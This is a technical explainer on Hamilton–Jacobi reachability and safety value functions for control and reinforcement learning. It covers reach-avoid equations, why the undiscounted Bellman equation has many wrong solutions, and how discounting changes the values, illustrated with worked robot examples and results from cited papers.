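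The order of the maximum and minimum determines which player sees the other's choice before acting. If a robot must go left or right and an opponent can block one side, the robot always fails when the opponent sees its choice first, but always gets through when it sees which side is blocked. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, let the opponent react to the controller's past and current actions but not its future ones, because they would rather overestimate the set of unsafe states than underestimate it. The method can be too pessimistic about quantities that are unknown but constant, such as a road's grip, because it lets the opponent change them from one instant to the next.

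Mitchell and colleagues also tested their method on air traffic in northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, they treated one as a pursuer trying to cause a conflict and the other as an evader, then swapped the roles. In about 1,600 examples, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

As long as the disturbance stays within its limits, the controller can keep the value from falling. Akametalu (2018) proves this in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* and adds that the limits don't have to hold everywhere. For example, to keep the value at 5 or more, they only need to hold in the states where the value is exactly 5. The value cannot drop below 5 without the system passing through those states, and there the controller can keep it from falling.

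### Failing at the end or at any time

An older kind of control problem scores a trajectory only by where it ends. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists this "terminal-set task" among the field's five standard tasks, along with the "avoid task". The terminal-set task scores a trajectory by its margin at the final time T, and the avoid task scores it by its lowest margin at any time up to T.

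If the warehouse robot's score is its margin at step 3, the short route scores 4 and the long route scores 3. The robot drives through the strip, and its score shows no sign of the failure. The one-step equation for this task is

Vₖ(x) = the maximum over u of Vₖ₋₁(x′)

It is the safety equation without l(x). Comparing with l(x) at every step makes a failure count even if the system later leaves the failure set.

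The two tasks are closely related, however, and Mitchell and colleagues used this connection in 2005. Mathematicians already had a well-developed theory of games scored at the final time, but such a game doesn't penalize a controller that enters the failure set and leaves before time runs out. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave the opponent an extra input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the system's speed. At 1 the system moves normally, and at 0 it freezes. If a trajectory enters the failure set, the opponent can freeze it there until the final time. On the short route, the opponent freezes the robot in the strip at step 1, so the robot's final margin is −1.

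Freezing cannot create failures that would not otherwise happen. A slowed or frozen trajectory visits only states that the original trajectory also visits, so if the original never enters the failure set, neither does the slowed one. The opponent can therefore force a failure at the final time in the modified game exactly when it can force one at some time in the original game. The resulting equation is

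∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

The 0 represents the option to freeze, which leaves the state where it is. In discrete time, this option gives

Vₖ(x) = min{ Vₖ₋₁(x), the maximum over u of Vₖ₋₁(x′) }

Starting from V₀ = l, this gives the same values as the safety update. Vₖ₋₁(x) is already a minimum that includes l(x), and any other term in that minimum is at least as high as the new maximum, because values never rise as the horizon grows.

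An earlier version by Mitchell and Tomlin took the minimum in a separate step at the end, but this was unsound for some problems with non-convex sets. Taking the minimum last is risky because the best policy may be different for each final time.

### When the value is exactly zero

The 2005 paper also states that the states with V ≤ 0 are exactly those from which the opponent can force a failure, counting a margin of zero as failure. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, July 2026) showed that this theorem needs another condition. For each state and action, the rates of change that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible rates is also possible. Tomlin co-wrote both papers.

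The counterexample is a point that moves forward at a constant speed towards a single forbidden spot straight ahead. The controller can push the point sideways at any speed up to 1, while the disturbance must push at exactly 1, either left or right. By switching direction fast enough, the disturbance can bring the point arbitrarily close to the forbidden spot, so the value is zero. But it cannot make the point hit the spot, because the controller can wait until the disturbance has pushed the point slightly to one side and then push the same way at full speed. The disturbance can cancel this push but cannot bring the point back. If the disturbance could also push at any speed up to 1, it could cancel every push from the beginning, and the point would hit the spot.

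Another difficulty is deciding whether a set includes its edge. Because the disturbance can react instantly, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues recommend that obstacles include their edges and targets exclude theirs. Researchers have not treated the edge consistently. A state with a value of zero counts as safe in Akametalu's thesis but as unsafe in the paper by Akametalu and colleagues from the same year.

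These corrections matter only where the value is exactly zero. In the continuous-time game, a positive value still means that the controller can avoid failure, and a negative value still means that the opponent can force it. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry. A designer who wants to be certain can require a positive value.

### Reaching a target without failing first

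A reach-avoid problem needs a second margin, g(x), which is zero or positive inside the target and negative outside it. The score for arriving at step s is the lowest of g(xₛ) and all the safety margins from the start up to step s. A trajectory's score is the highest of these over all s, and the reach-avoid value R(x) is the best trajectory score that any policy can achieve.

The derivation again separates now from later. Arriving now scores min{l(x), g(x)}. Arriving later scores at most min{l(x), R(x′)}, because the current safety margin still counts. Since l(x) caps both, the equation is

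R(x) = min{ l(x), max{ g(x), the maximum over u of R(x′) } }

This is the undiscounted equation of Hsu and colleagues with the signs reversed. Margellos and Lygeros had earlier treated the continuous-time problem with an opponent in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (2009).

Suppose the warehouse robot's target is the open floor at the end of either route, with g = 1 there and g = −1 everywhere else. On the short route, the robot reaches the target at step 2, where R = 1. At step 1 it is in the strip, and this violation makes R = min{−1, max(−1, 1)} = −1 even though the robot later reaches the target. On the long route, R is 1 at every step, including the start, where R = min{2, max(−1, 1)} = 1.

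However, a failure after arrival does not count. Once g(x) is positive, the maximum of g(x) and R(x′) stays positive whatever happens later. Hsu and colleagues point out that a system can succeed from a doomed state if it reaches the target before it fails. From some other states, the system could either reach the target or stay safe forever, but it cannot reach the target without failing first, so these states fail the combined task. Taking the overlap between the set of states that can reach the target and the set that can stay safe forever therefore gives the wrong answer.

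Following the highest value is also less reliable here than in the pure safety problem. If the robot can wait at step 2 of the long route, waiting and moving on both lead to a state with R = 1. A robot that breaks this tie arbitrarily could keep waiting and never arrive, even though every state it visits has a positive value.

With a fixed final time, the avoid task is not a special case of the reach-avoid task, because reach-avoid always requires the system to reach a target. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues combine the two by also letting the system succeed if it stays safe until the final time and ends in a chosen set. If there is no target to reach and the final set adds no requirement, the result is the ordinary safety value. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation stays the same, and only the values at the final time change.

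## Why does the one-step equation have many wrong solutions?

Suppose a parked robot has a margin of 1 and stays where it is forever. Its worst margin is 1, so its safety value is 1. The one-step equation for this state is

V = min{1, V}

and every number up to 1 satisfies it. With V = 0.3, the equation reads 0.3 = min{1, 0.3}. With V = −50, it reads −50 = min{1, −50}, which is also true, although a value of −50 would mean that the robot is bound to fail. The equation rules out only the numbers above 1.

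The equation relates a state's value to the margin there and the values of the possible next states. If a system can cycle through the same states forever, the equation can hold with the same low value at every state in the cycle, even if none of them is a failure.

Larger systems have the same problem. Akametalu and colleagues point out that any constant c below the lowest margin is a solution, because min{l(x), c} = c in every state. The lowest margin in the warehouse example is −1, so a value of −5 everywhere satisfies the equation, which would mean that failure is unavoidable from anywhere in the building.

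A solution can also be wrong in only some states. In the next table, the end of the long route has a value of −2 instead of 3, and the other values follow from the equation.

| State | Margin | Safety value | A wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, step 3 onward | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Long route, step 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Long route, step 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Short route, step 2 onward | 4 | 4 | 4 |
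| Short route, step 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Start | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The value at the start is min{2, max(−1, −2)} = −1. Because the wrong solution gives the long route too low a value, a robot that always moves to the state with the highest value would now take the short route through the strip and fail.

### Differences that need not shrink

The Bellman operator puts a guessed value function into the right-hand side of the equation and returns a new value function. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a function that the operator leaves unchanged.

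Suppose two guesses differ by at most 0.5 in every state. Their best next values also differ by at most 0.5, because changing each number in a list by at most 0.5 changes the largest number by at most 0.5. Taking the minimum of each best next value and the same margin cannot increase this difference. The update therefore never increases the largest difference between two guesses, but it may not shrink it. For the parked robot, guesses of 0.3 and 0.8 stay unchanged however often the update is repeated.

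By contrast, the one-step equation for a discounted sum has only one solution. If the robot earns a reward of 1 at each step and γ is 0.9, the update replaces W with 1 + 0.9W. Guesses of 0.3 and 0.8 become 1.27 and 1.72, so the gap between them falls from 0.5 to 0.45. After 50 updates the gap is below 0.003, and both guesses are close to the right answer, 10. This operator is a contraction, and a contraction cannot have two fixed points because it would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

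Without discounting, the equation for a sum of rewards can also have many solutions. If the parked robot earns nothing, the equation is W = 0 + W, which every number satisfies. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually avoids this by discounting, and most researchers who learn safety values add a discount factor too. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, states that the undiscounted safety equation is unsuitable as a direct target for learning because it is not a contraction.

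### The largest solution

Among all the solutions, the true safety value is the largest. A system that always moves to the next state with the highest V keeps its margin at or above the value at the start, and the same argument works for any solution W. If the system starts at x₀ and always moves to the next state with the highest W, then

l(xₜ) ≥ W(xₜ) ≥ W(x₀) at every time t

The worst margin along this trajectory is at least W(x₀). V(x₀) is the highest worst margin that any policy can achieve, so V(x₀) ≥ W(x₀). Since V is itself a solution, it is the largest one.

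Wrong solutions can therefore classify safe states as unsafe, but never unsafe states as safe. If an exact solution gives a state a value of zero or more, the state is safe, and a system that follows the solution from there will stay safe. In the table, the robot following the wrong solution goes through the strip only because that solution gives the start a negative value, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

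The proof assumes only that W(x) is no higher than the margin and no higher than the best next value, which is weaker than the full equation. An engineer can check these two conditions for any proposed W, and if they hold in every state, W is a lower bound on the safety value.

However, the conditions have to hold exactly. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a robot through 200 positions with a margin of 1 and then into a failure state with a margin of −1, where it stays. Failure is unavoidable from every position, so each has a safety value of −1. Suppose we instead assign the first position a value of 1 and lower the value by 0.01 at each step until it reaches −1. The equation is off by only 0.01 at each position, yet about half of the positions appear safe. Castellano and colleagues make the general point that learned safety values of finite accuracy do not preserve the guarantee of staying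 safe forever.

### Starting from the margin

Starting from V₀ = l, as is usual, leads to the right solution. V never exceeds l, and updating two functions keeps them in order if one is at or below the other in every state. Updating V leaves it unchanged, so every later Vₖ stays at or above V. The values also never rise from one update to the next, because each update extends the horizon by a step.

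In a model with finitely many states, every value equals one of finitely many margins. The values therefore cannot keep falling, so eventually an update leaves them unchanged, which means they solve the equation. This solution is at least as large as V, and no solution is larger than V, so it equals V.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) applied this to a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must stay inside a square and out of a round obstacle. They divided the car's positions and headings into about 1.7 million cells. Each cell contains many states, so they computed a lower and an upper bound on the true values of those states. The bounds stopped changing after 89 rounds of updates. The researchers used the lower bounds to prove 973,616 cells safe and the upper bounds to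 prove 464,032 doomed, which left about 17 per cent undecided. They then simulated the car for 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and its margin never fell below the cell's lower bound.

Other starting points also work, under a condition. If the procedure starts from a guess g, then after k updates the value of x is

the maximum over policies of min{ l(x₀), …, l(xₖ₋₁), g(xₖ) }

The initial guess acts as a score for the state where the system ends up, and without discounting, the weight of that score doesn't shrink as the updates repeat. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, prove that the updates converge to the true value if the initial guess is at or above the true value in every state. With any other guess, the result may be too low but not too high.

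Herbert and colleagues tested several starting guesses on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must keep out of a forbidden stretch. When they started from a guess that was negative everywhere, the updates got stuck and marked every state as unsafe. They describe this guess as fairly unrealistic, and almost all the others gave the correct answer, including one built from randomly placed circles. Judging from the formula, this is probably because a low guess in one region does no harm if the system can safely travel to a region where the guess is high enough.

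This lets engineers reuse an old value function when a system changes. Herbert and colleagues simulated a drone whose mass rose from 5 to 5.25 while the possible wind grew stronger. Both changes can only lower the safety value, so the old values were at or above the new ones and the theorem guaranteed the right answer. The calculation took 2.8 hours starting from the old values, compared with 3.7 hours starting from the margin. If the drone becomes lighter and the wind weaker, the old values may be too low. The theorem then guarantees only a cautious answer, although the updates still found the correct one in their test.

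Starting from below is useful when there is no time to run the updates until they converge. Values that start from the margin are too optimistic until then. In the braking example, the car at 70 mph starts with a value of 40 metres, even though it will certainly hit the wall. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) starts from a function that an engineer designed to mark out a safe region. If the initial function is conservative, it stays conservative after every update, so a robot can use it while the calculation is still running.

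### Learning from arbitrary guesses

In reinforcement learning, the program usually has no model of the system. It starts with a neural network whose outputs are more or less arbitrary, so its first estimates may lie below the true values. It then moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation, which it computes from its own estimate for the next state.

First training the network to match the margin would help, but errors would still arise later. If an error lowers the parked robot's estimate from 1 to 0.4, the next update gives min{1, 0.4} = 0.4, so the error stays. If an error raises the estimate to 1.6, the next update brings it back to 1. In a finite model with exact updates, estimates that are too high always come down eventually, but estimates that are too low may stay too low forever.

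One way to avoid the problem is to use a finite time horizon. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains a network backwards from a final time. The value at each time then depends only on values at later times and never on itself, so the method doesn't need a discount factor to single out one solution. The learned values account only for failures up to the final time.

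### Only safe or unsafe

Castellano and colleagues keep the infinite horizon and simplify the values instead. Their "binary Bellman equation" labels each state-action pair safe or unsafe. A pair is unsafe if the state is in the failure set or if every action in the next state is unsafe, and safe otherwise. For the parked robot, this equation has two solutions, "safe" and "unsafe", while the graded equation has infinitely many.

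Labelling everything unsafe always solves the binary equation. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution marks out a set of states where the system can remain forever without failing, as long as it takes only actions labelled safe. They also prove that the system cannot enter this set from outside without failing on the way. If a non-failure state had an action leading into the set, the equation would label that action safe, and the state would already belong to the set.

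They call such a set "maximal", but it can be much smaller than the full safe set. In the warehouse, one solution labels only the open floor beyond the strip as safe. The robot can reach that floor from the start only by driving through the strip, so the equation lets the start and the whole long route count as unsafe.

Known safe states help rule out wrong solutions. If a solution labels one state safe, it must also label safe every state from which the system can reach that state without failing. A few known safe states are therefore enough to determine the whole solution if the system can reach one of them from every safe state.

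The learning algorithm of Castellano and colleagues uses this idea. It trains a neural network on a fixed collection of examples known to be safe, together with examples from experience that the equation labels unsafe. The program repeats the following steps:

- It runs the system, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently labels safe.
- It uses the equation and the network's current output to find the unsafe examples in the recorded experience.
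- It trains the network until its output matches every label, then recomputes the labels and trains again if any of them no longer match.

Castellano and colleagues report that the known safe examples helped to keep the network from labelling everything unsafe.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that has to stay above the horizontal, with five possible torques and episodes of 200 steps. They compared it with a network trained on the discounted safety equation of Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, using a discount factor of 0.9999. In principle, that network's safe actions are those with a value of zero or more, but its policies were safe in every episode only when the researchers set the threshold high enough above zero. The higher threshold ruled out many actions, so the policies explored less. The binary method allowed a wider choice of actions with its threshold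 fixed at one half. Its safety rate was perfect according to the paper's text and "almost perfect" according to a figure caption.

The pendulum's motion is described by only an angle and a speed, so the test is small. The two methods also received different information. The binary method had examples of safe states, while the discounted method had the distance to failure at each step. The experiment shows that learning without a discount factor can work, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the binary equation and how much from the known safe states.

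### When wrong solutions are too optimistic

In reach-avoid problems, the errors go the other way. Suppose a robot can wait forever in a state with a safety margin of 1 and a target margin of −1. The reach-avoid equation for this state is

R = min{ 1, max(−1, R) }

and every number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. The correct value is −1, because a robot that waits forever never arrives. The true value is now the smallest solution, and a wrong one can report success where there is none. Tabbara and colleagues therefore start the undiscounted version of this calculation from the lower of the two margins, which is the score for having already arrived, and let the values rise.

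The same happens when chance affects the outcome and the value is the probability of reaching a target. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) notes that a probability of 1 in every state always satisfies the Bellman equation, and that the true probabilities are the smallest solution. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, give an example in which a system can either wait or take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 0.5. The equation allows any value from 0.5 upwards for waiting. A learner that settles on 0.9 for waiting will wait forever and never reach the target.

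Xuan and Wang remove the ambiguity by finding the states that cause it and setting their values directly. For a given policy, their program first learns a discounted value, which is zero exactly where the policy can never reach the target. It sets the probability to zero in those states and then solves the undiscounted equation for the rest, where only one solution remains. It then improves the policy, changing an action only if the new one is strictly better, and repeats the process. They tested the method on a grid world in which a robot had to visit two places in order and avoid traps, and each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. After seven improvements, the program found a policy that succeeded with a probability of 0.78, the highest possible.

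## How does discounting leave a single solution, and what does it distort?

For the parked robot, the undiscounted equation V = min{1, V} holds for every number up to 1. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, use a modified equation that has only one solution:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), the maximum over actions u of V(x′) }

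The right-hand side of the discounted equation is a weighted average of the current margin and the original right-hand side. With γ = 0.9, the parked robot's equation becomes V = 0.1 + 0.9 min{1, V}, and only V = 1 satisfies it. A guess of 0.3 rises to 0.37 after one update and 0.433 after two, while a guess of −50 rises to −44.9 after one. Both keep rising towards 1 with further updates.

Hsu et al. and *λ-Reachability* interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after the current step. If it ends, with probability 1 − γ, the worst margin is l(x). Otherwise, the worst margin is the smaller of l(x) and the lowest later margin. This interpretation is approximate because the equation compares l(x) with an average over possible endings instead of averaging the worst margin for each ending.

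### Why only one solution remains

The weighted average makes the update a contraction. To prove this, let A and B be any two guesses, and D the largest difference between them in any state.

As with the undiscounted update, the best next values under A and B differ by at most D. Taking the minimum with the margin cannot widen this difference, because for any numbers a and b,

|min(l, a) − min(l, b)| ≤ |a − b|

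If a and b are both below l, the two sides are equal. If neither is below l, the left side is zero. If only b is below l, the left side is l − b, which is at most a − b.

Finally, the term (1 − γ) l(x) is the same for both guesses, so it cancels, and γ multiplies what remains. After the update, the guesses differ by at most γD in every state. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. After k updates, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value.

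Akametalu and colleagues had proved the same property for a different discounted equation in 2018. Their proof also covers the case with an opponent, because a maximum over actions of a minimum over disturbances cannot change by more than D either. As a check, they ran their updates from a guess of zero everywhere and again from their usual starting point, and the two results differed by at most 0.0003.

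A contraction also lets an engineer estimate how far a guess is from the solution. If one update changes the guess by at most ε, the guess is within ε/(1 − γ) of the solution. Akametalu and colleagues suggest using this bound when a system's model changes slightly. The engineer applies one update to each of two guesses, the old value function and the margin, then starts from the one with the smaller bound.

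The undiscounted equation has no such bound. On the conveyor belt that carries a robot through 200 positions and then into failure, a guess that violated the equation by only 0.01 at each step made half the belt look safe. With γ = 0.9, an equation error of 0.01 puts the value off by at most 0.1. With γ = 0.999, the bound is 10, which is useless when the margins lie between −1 and 1.

### What this gives a learning program

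Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, stores an estimate Q(x, u) for each state and action. After each step it observes, the program moves the estimate part of the way towards

(1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), the maximum over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

The procedure needs no model of the system, only the margin and the next state. Hsu and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid version converges to the right answer with probability 1 when there are finitely many states and actions. The program must keep trying every action in every state, and its step sizes must shrink so that they add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Q-learning with ordinary rewards converges under essentially the same conditions.

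The proof does not extend to neural networks. A table stores each state's estimate separately, but adjusting a network to fit one state also changes its output for others. This fitting can widen the largest difference between two guesses by more than discounting narrows it. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact update for its discounted equation is a contraction, but leaves open whether training a network on that equation converges.

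Researchers still use neural networks because tables and grids become too large as the number of state variables grows. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for grid methods at about five continuous state variables. Fisac and colleagues checked their Q-learning results against exact and numerical solutions on small problems, then used networks to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

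### A failure that lies k steps ahead

The single solution usually differs from the true safety value. Suppose that, whatever actions it takes, a system has a margin of 1 for k steps and then a margin of −1 forever. Its safety value is −1 throughout.

In the failure state, the discounted equation also gives −1. One step earlier it gives (1 − γ) − γ, or 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the gap between the value and 1 by γ, so k steps before the failure the value is

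1 − 2γᵏ

This is positive once γᵏ falls below one half, so a doomed state looks safe if the failure is far enough away. Raising γ increases that distance but slows convergence. The last column of the table shows how many updates it takes to bring the parked robot's value from a guess of −50 to within 0.1 of the right value.

| Discount factor | Doomed states look safe from | Updates to correct the parked robot |
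|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure | 60 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 621 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 6,232 |

On the conveyor belt with γ = 0.99, the last 68 positions before the failure have negative values and the other 132 look safe. That stretch lasts about seven seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second, but less than a second and a half for one that acts 50 times a second. The same discount factor can therefore be adequate for one robot and give another far too little warning.

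With discounting, the score a designer gives a collision can also change the sign of the value, whereas without discounting it affects only how far below zero the value is. If the failure state has a margin of −9 instead of −1, the value k steps earlier is 1 − 10γᵏ, and with γ = 0.9 a doomed state looks safe from 22 steps before the failure instead of 7. A designer can therefore detect doomed states earlier by scoring failures more harshly, but this brings back the problem of choosing a large enough penalty, which the minimum was supposed to avoid.

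Discounting can also change what the robot does. Suppose the warehouse robot can stay in a narrow aisle, where its margin is 0.2 forever, or step onto a belt, where its margin is 1 for ten steps before it fails. Without discounting, the safety value is 0.2 for the aisle and −1 for the belt. With γ = 0.9, the aisle's value is still 0.2 but the belt's is about 0.3, so the robot steps onto the belt. With γ = 0.99, the belt's value is about −0.8, and the robot stays in the aisle.

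### Shifting the margin before discounting

Akametalu and colleagues discount the margins directly, but shift them first. Simply multiplying the margin at step t by γᵗ would shrink positive margins towards zero, so a safe moment far in the future would look worse than the same moment now. A minimum ignores high numbers, so discounting should make later terms higher. Akametalu and colleagues therefore subtract L, an upper limit on the margin, which makes every term zero or negative. They discount the result and add L back at the end:

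S(x) = L + the maximum over policies of the minimum over t of γᵗ (l(xₜ) − L)

In the example with L = 1, the shifted margin is 0 for k steps and then −2. The lowest discounted term is −2γᵏ, so S is 1 − 2γᵏ. This matches the value from Fisac and colleagues' equation because the margin stays at its upper limit until the failure. With γ = 0.9, raising L to 2 makes doomed states look safe from 4 steps away instead of 7, so L should be no higher than necessary.

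Because S can be positive in doomed states, Akametalu and colleagues raise the threshold for calling a state safe. Suppose that from any doomed state, failure comes within T steps under every policy. At the moment of failure the shifted margin is −L or lower, and discounting multiplies it by at least γᵀ. A doomed state therefore has

S(x) ≤ L(1 − γᵀ)

and any state with a higher S is safe. On the conveyor belt with γ = 0.99, T = 200 and L = 1, the corrected threshold is about 0.87. The first position has an S of about 0.73, so the corrected rule classifies it as unsafe, which is right. But the rule also rejects a robot parked forever with a margin of 0.5. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.18 and the parked robot passes.

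The researchers tested both thresholds on a point moving along a line with limited acceleration, which had to stay within position and speed limits. With a worst-case delay of 2 time units, the corrected threshold was 18 per cent of L at the lower of two discount rates and 33 per cent at the higher. The true safe set lay between the sets defined by the two thresholds, and the lower discount rate gave tighter bounds. To use the correction, an engineer has to know T, the longest time that failure can be delayed once it is unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues needed the same quantity to calculate a sufficient penalty.

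### Keeping the sign

Another scheme multiplies only the next value by γ. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Inifinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for reach-avoid problems with an opponent. For safety alone and without an opponent, the equation is

V(x) = min{ l(x), γ × the maximum over u of V(x′) }

The contraction proof works as before, except that γ is now applied before the minimum is taken. The solution is the best achievable minimum of γᵗ l(xₜ), the unshifted formula that Akametalu and colleagues rejected. Its advantage is that discounting never changes the sign of a margin, because γᵗ is positive. In the worked example, the value k steps before failure is −γᵏ, which is negative for every k and every positive γ.

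The disadvantage is that every safe state gets a value of 0, whatever its safety margin. For the parked robot, the equation is V = min{1, γV}, and its only solution is 0. The value is also 0 along any other safe trajectory, because the discounted margins shrink towards zero over an infinite horizon. Li and colleagues prove that the value is never positive and equals zero exactly on the safe set.

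The next table compares the schemes with γ = 0.9 and L = 1.

| Situation | Safety value | Fisac's equation and the shifted minimum | Discounting only the next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 1 forever | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin 0.2 forever | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Failure in 5 steps | −1 | −0.18 | −0.59 |
| Failure in 10 steps | −1 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| Failure in 50 steps | −1 | 0.99 | −0.005 |

With the last scheme, the robot correctly stays in the narrow aisle, since 0 is higher than −0.35. But a wide aisle also has a value of 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to a narrow one. Cumulative costs that are zero outside the failure set have the same weakness.

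### How exact is the sign?

El-Hajj and colleagues use the sign-keeping form in continuous time and write that it "preserves the exact semantics of the original reachability problem". They mainly study systems that try to reach a set. Their function g is negative inside the set and zero or positive outside, and the value is the lowest discounted g that the system can achieve.

The paper first states that the system can reach the set exactly when this value is zero or less, but a later proposition requires the value to be strictly less than zero. Over an infinite horizon, only the strict version is right. If the set is out of reach, g never becomes negative, but the discounted g still shrinks towards zero, so the value is exactly zero. The non-strict rule would therefore count every system as able to reach every set.

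With a finite horizon, the value can be positive. If the margin stays at 1 for T steps, the lowest discounted margin is γᵀ. The value's sign then separates states that fail within the horizon from those that keep a positive margin, although the positive values shrink toward zero as the horizon grows.

El-Hajj and colleagues also tested the infinite-horizon version on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to avoid a round obstacle. They report that the boundary where the learned value crosses zero closely matches the boundary of the undiscounted safety value. In the exact discounted solution, though, the value rises to zero at the edge of the safe set and stays there instead of crossing it, so a small error in the network can move the apparent boundary a long way.

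The test also favoured the method, because with the speed, turning rate and obstacle size that the paper lists, a car that cannot avoid the obstacle hits it within about a second. At the paper's discount rate, a margin one second away keeps 37 per cent of its size, but a margin 20 seconds away would keep about two billionths, which a network could not distinguish from zero. The claim of exactness therefore holds for the strict sign of the exact solution, but a learned approximation can easily get that sign wrong when failures are distant.

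For reach-avoid problems, the same form works better. A successful robot arrives after a finite number of steps, so its value is strictly positive. Li and colleagues prove that, for any γ below 1, the value is positive at exactly the states from which the robot can succeed. Later arrivals are discounted more, so Tabbara and colleagues can use a positive lower bound on the value to bound the arrival time. If the target margin is never above 1 and γ is 0.95, a value of at least 0.5 guarantees arrival within 13 steps, since 0.95¹⁴ is below 0.5.

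Li and colleagues also show when the value changes smoothly between neighbouring states, which makes it easier for a network to learn. Their condition is that γ times the factor by which one step can drive nearby states apart is below 1. If that factor is 1.05, γ has to be below about 0.95. Guaranteeing smoothness for systems whose trajectories spread apart therefore requires heavy discounting, which makes distant events harder to detect.

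To guard against errors in the network, Li and colleagues subtract a small number λ in each update. They prove that this lowers the value by at least λ and at most λ/(1 − γ), so the learned set of successful states is conservative. The method suits reach-avoid problems, where success has a positive value. In a pure safety problem, every safe state has a value of exactly 0 before the subtraction, so subtracting any amount would classify them all as unsafe unless the threshold were lowered too.

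### Which way the error goes

The discounted solution to the equation of Fisac and colleagues is at or above the true safety value in every state, so any error makes a state look safer than it is. If the true value V goes into the right-hand side, the minimum equals V(x), and the result is (1 − γ) l(x) + γV(x). This average is at least V(x) because the margin l(x) is never below V(x). Starting from V, the first update therefore raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged, and the later updates that lead to the discounted solution cannot bring it below V(x).

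A negative discounted value therefore proves that failure is unavoidable, but a positive one doesn't prove that the state is safe. A safety filter that relies on the sign could let a robot enter a state where failure is unavoidable and intervene too late. Without discounting, wrong solutions that satisfy the equation exactly err toward caution, so they never make such a state look safe. The worked example shows that the exact solution of the earlier safety-only method's equation is optimistic, although Li and colleagues describe that method as learning a conservative approximation of the safe set.

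Hsu and colleagues' discounted reach-avoid equation errs towards caution instead. With the signs reversed to match the convention used here, it is

R(x) = (1 − γ) min{ l(x), g(x) } + γ min{ l(x), max{ g(x), the maximum over u of R(x′) } }

where g is the target margin. The difference comes from how each equation scores an episode that ends early. In the safety problem, a robot whose episode ends before it fails counts as safe. In the reach-avoid problem, a robot whose episode ends before it arrives counts as having failed the task.

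Suppose a robot has a safety margin of 1 throughout and reaches the target in k steps, with a target margin of −1 before it arrives and 1 afterwards. Its true value is 1, but its discounted value is

2γᵏ − 1

In the worked example with the signs reversed, a robot seven steps from its target looks unable to reach it when γ = 0.9.

Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any γ below 1, the set of states with successful values lies inside the true set, and that raising γ never shrinks the first set. As γ approaches 1, this set approaches the true one if the true set has an interior and the value is not flat along its boundary. In their particle problem, the set that tabular Q-learning found started close to the target and spread outwards as γ rose.

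Changing how an early ending counts would not make the safety-only equation usefully cautious. If ending early scored −1, the parked robot's equation with γ = 0.9 would be V = −0.1 + 0.9 min{1, V}, whose only solution is −1. A robot that has to stay safe forever never completes its task, so every episode would end in failure.

The theorem guarantees a cautious result only for the exact solution. Hsu and colleagues also trained neural networks and compared their predictions with the results of running the learned policies. The networks wrongly predicted success at rates of 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two simulated cars that had to reach a small circle without leaving a larger one, 20 per cent for a simulated moon lander, and 23.3 per cent for a game in which one car tried to catch another. To remove these errors, the researchers suggest simulating the learned policy before relying on it, which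 works if the simulator is accurate.

### Raising the discount factor during training

As γ approaches 1, the solutions of both discounted equations approach the true values. But a program that starts with γ close to 1 learns slowly (the parked robot needed 6,232 updates), so researchers often start with a lower γ and raise it during training. They use the values from each stage as the starting guess for the next.

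Raising γ lowers the safety equation's solution or leaves it unchanged, so each stage starts from values at or above the new solution and brings them down. With exact updates, an engineer could set γ to 1 at the end, because Herbert and colleagues proved that the undiscounted updates converge to the true value from any guess at or above it. A learned network has no such guarantee, since errors can push some estimates below the true value, and updates with γ = 1 don't bring them back up.

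The direction of the error matters if a robot uses the values while it is still learning. Early safety values mark too many states as safe, so a filter based on them would permit too much, while one based on early reach-avoid values would permit too little. Hsu and colleagues cite this caution as a reason to use reach-avoid values to limit what a robot may try while exploring. In their particle problem, the sets the networks learned were also generally too small, with some errors near the boundary. The researchers conclude that networks can approximate the right values if γ rises slowly.

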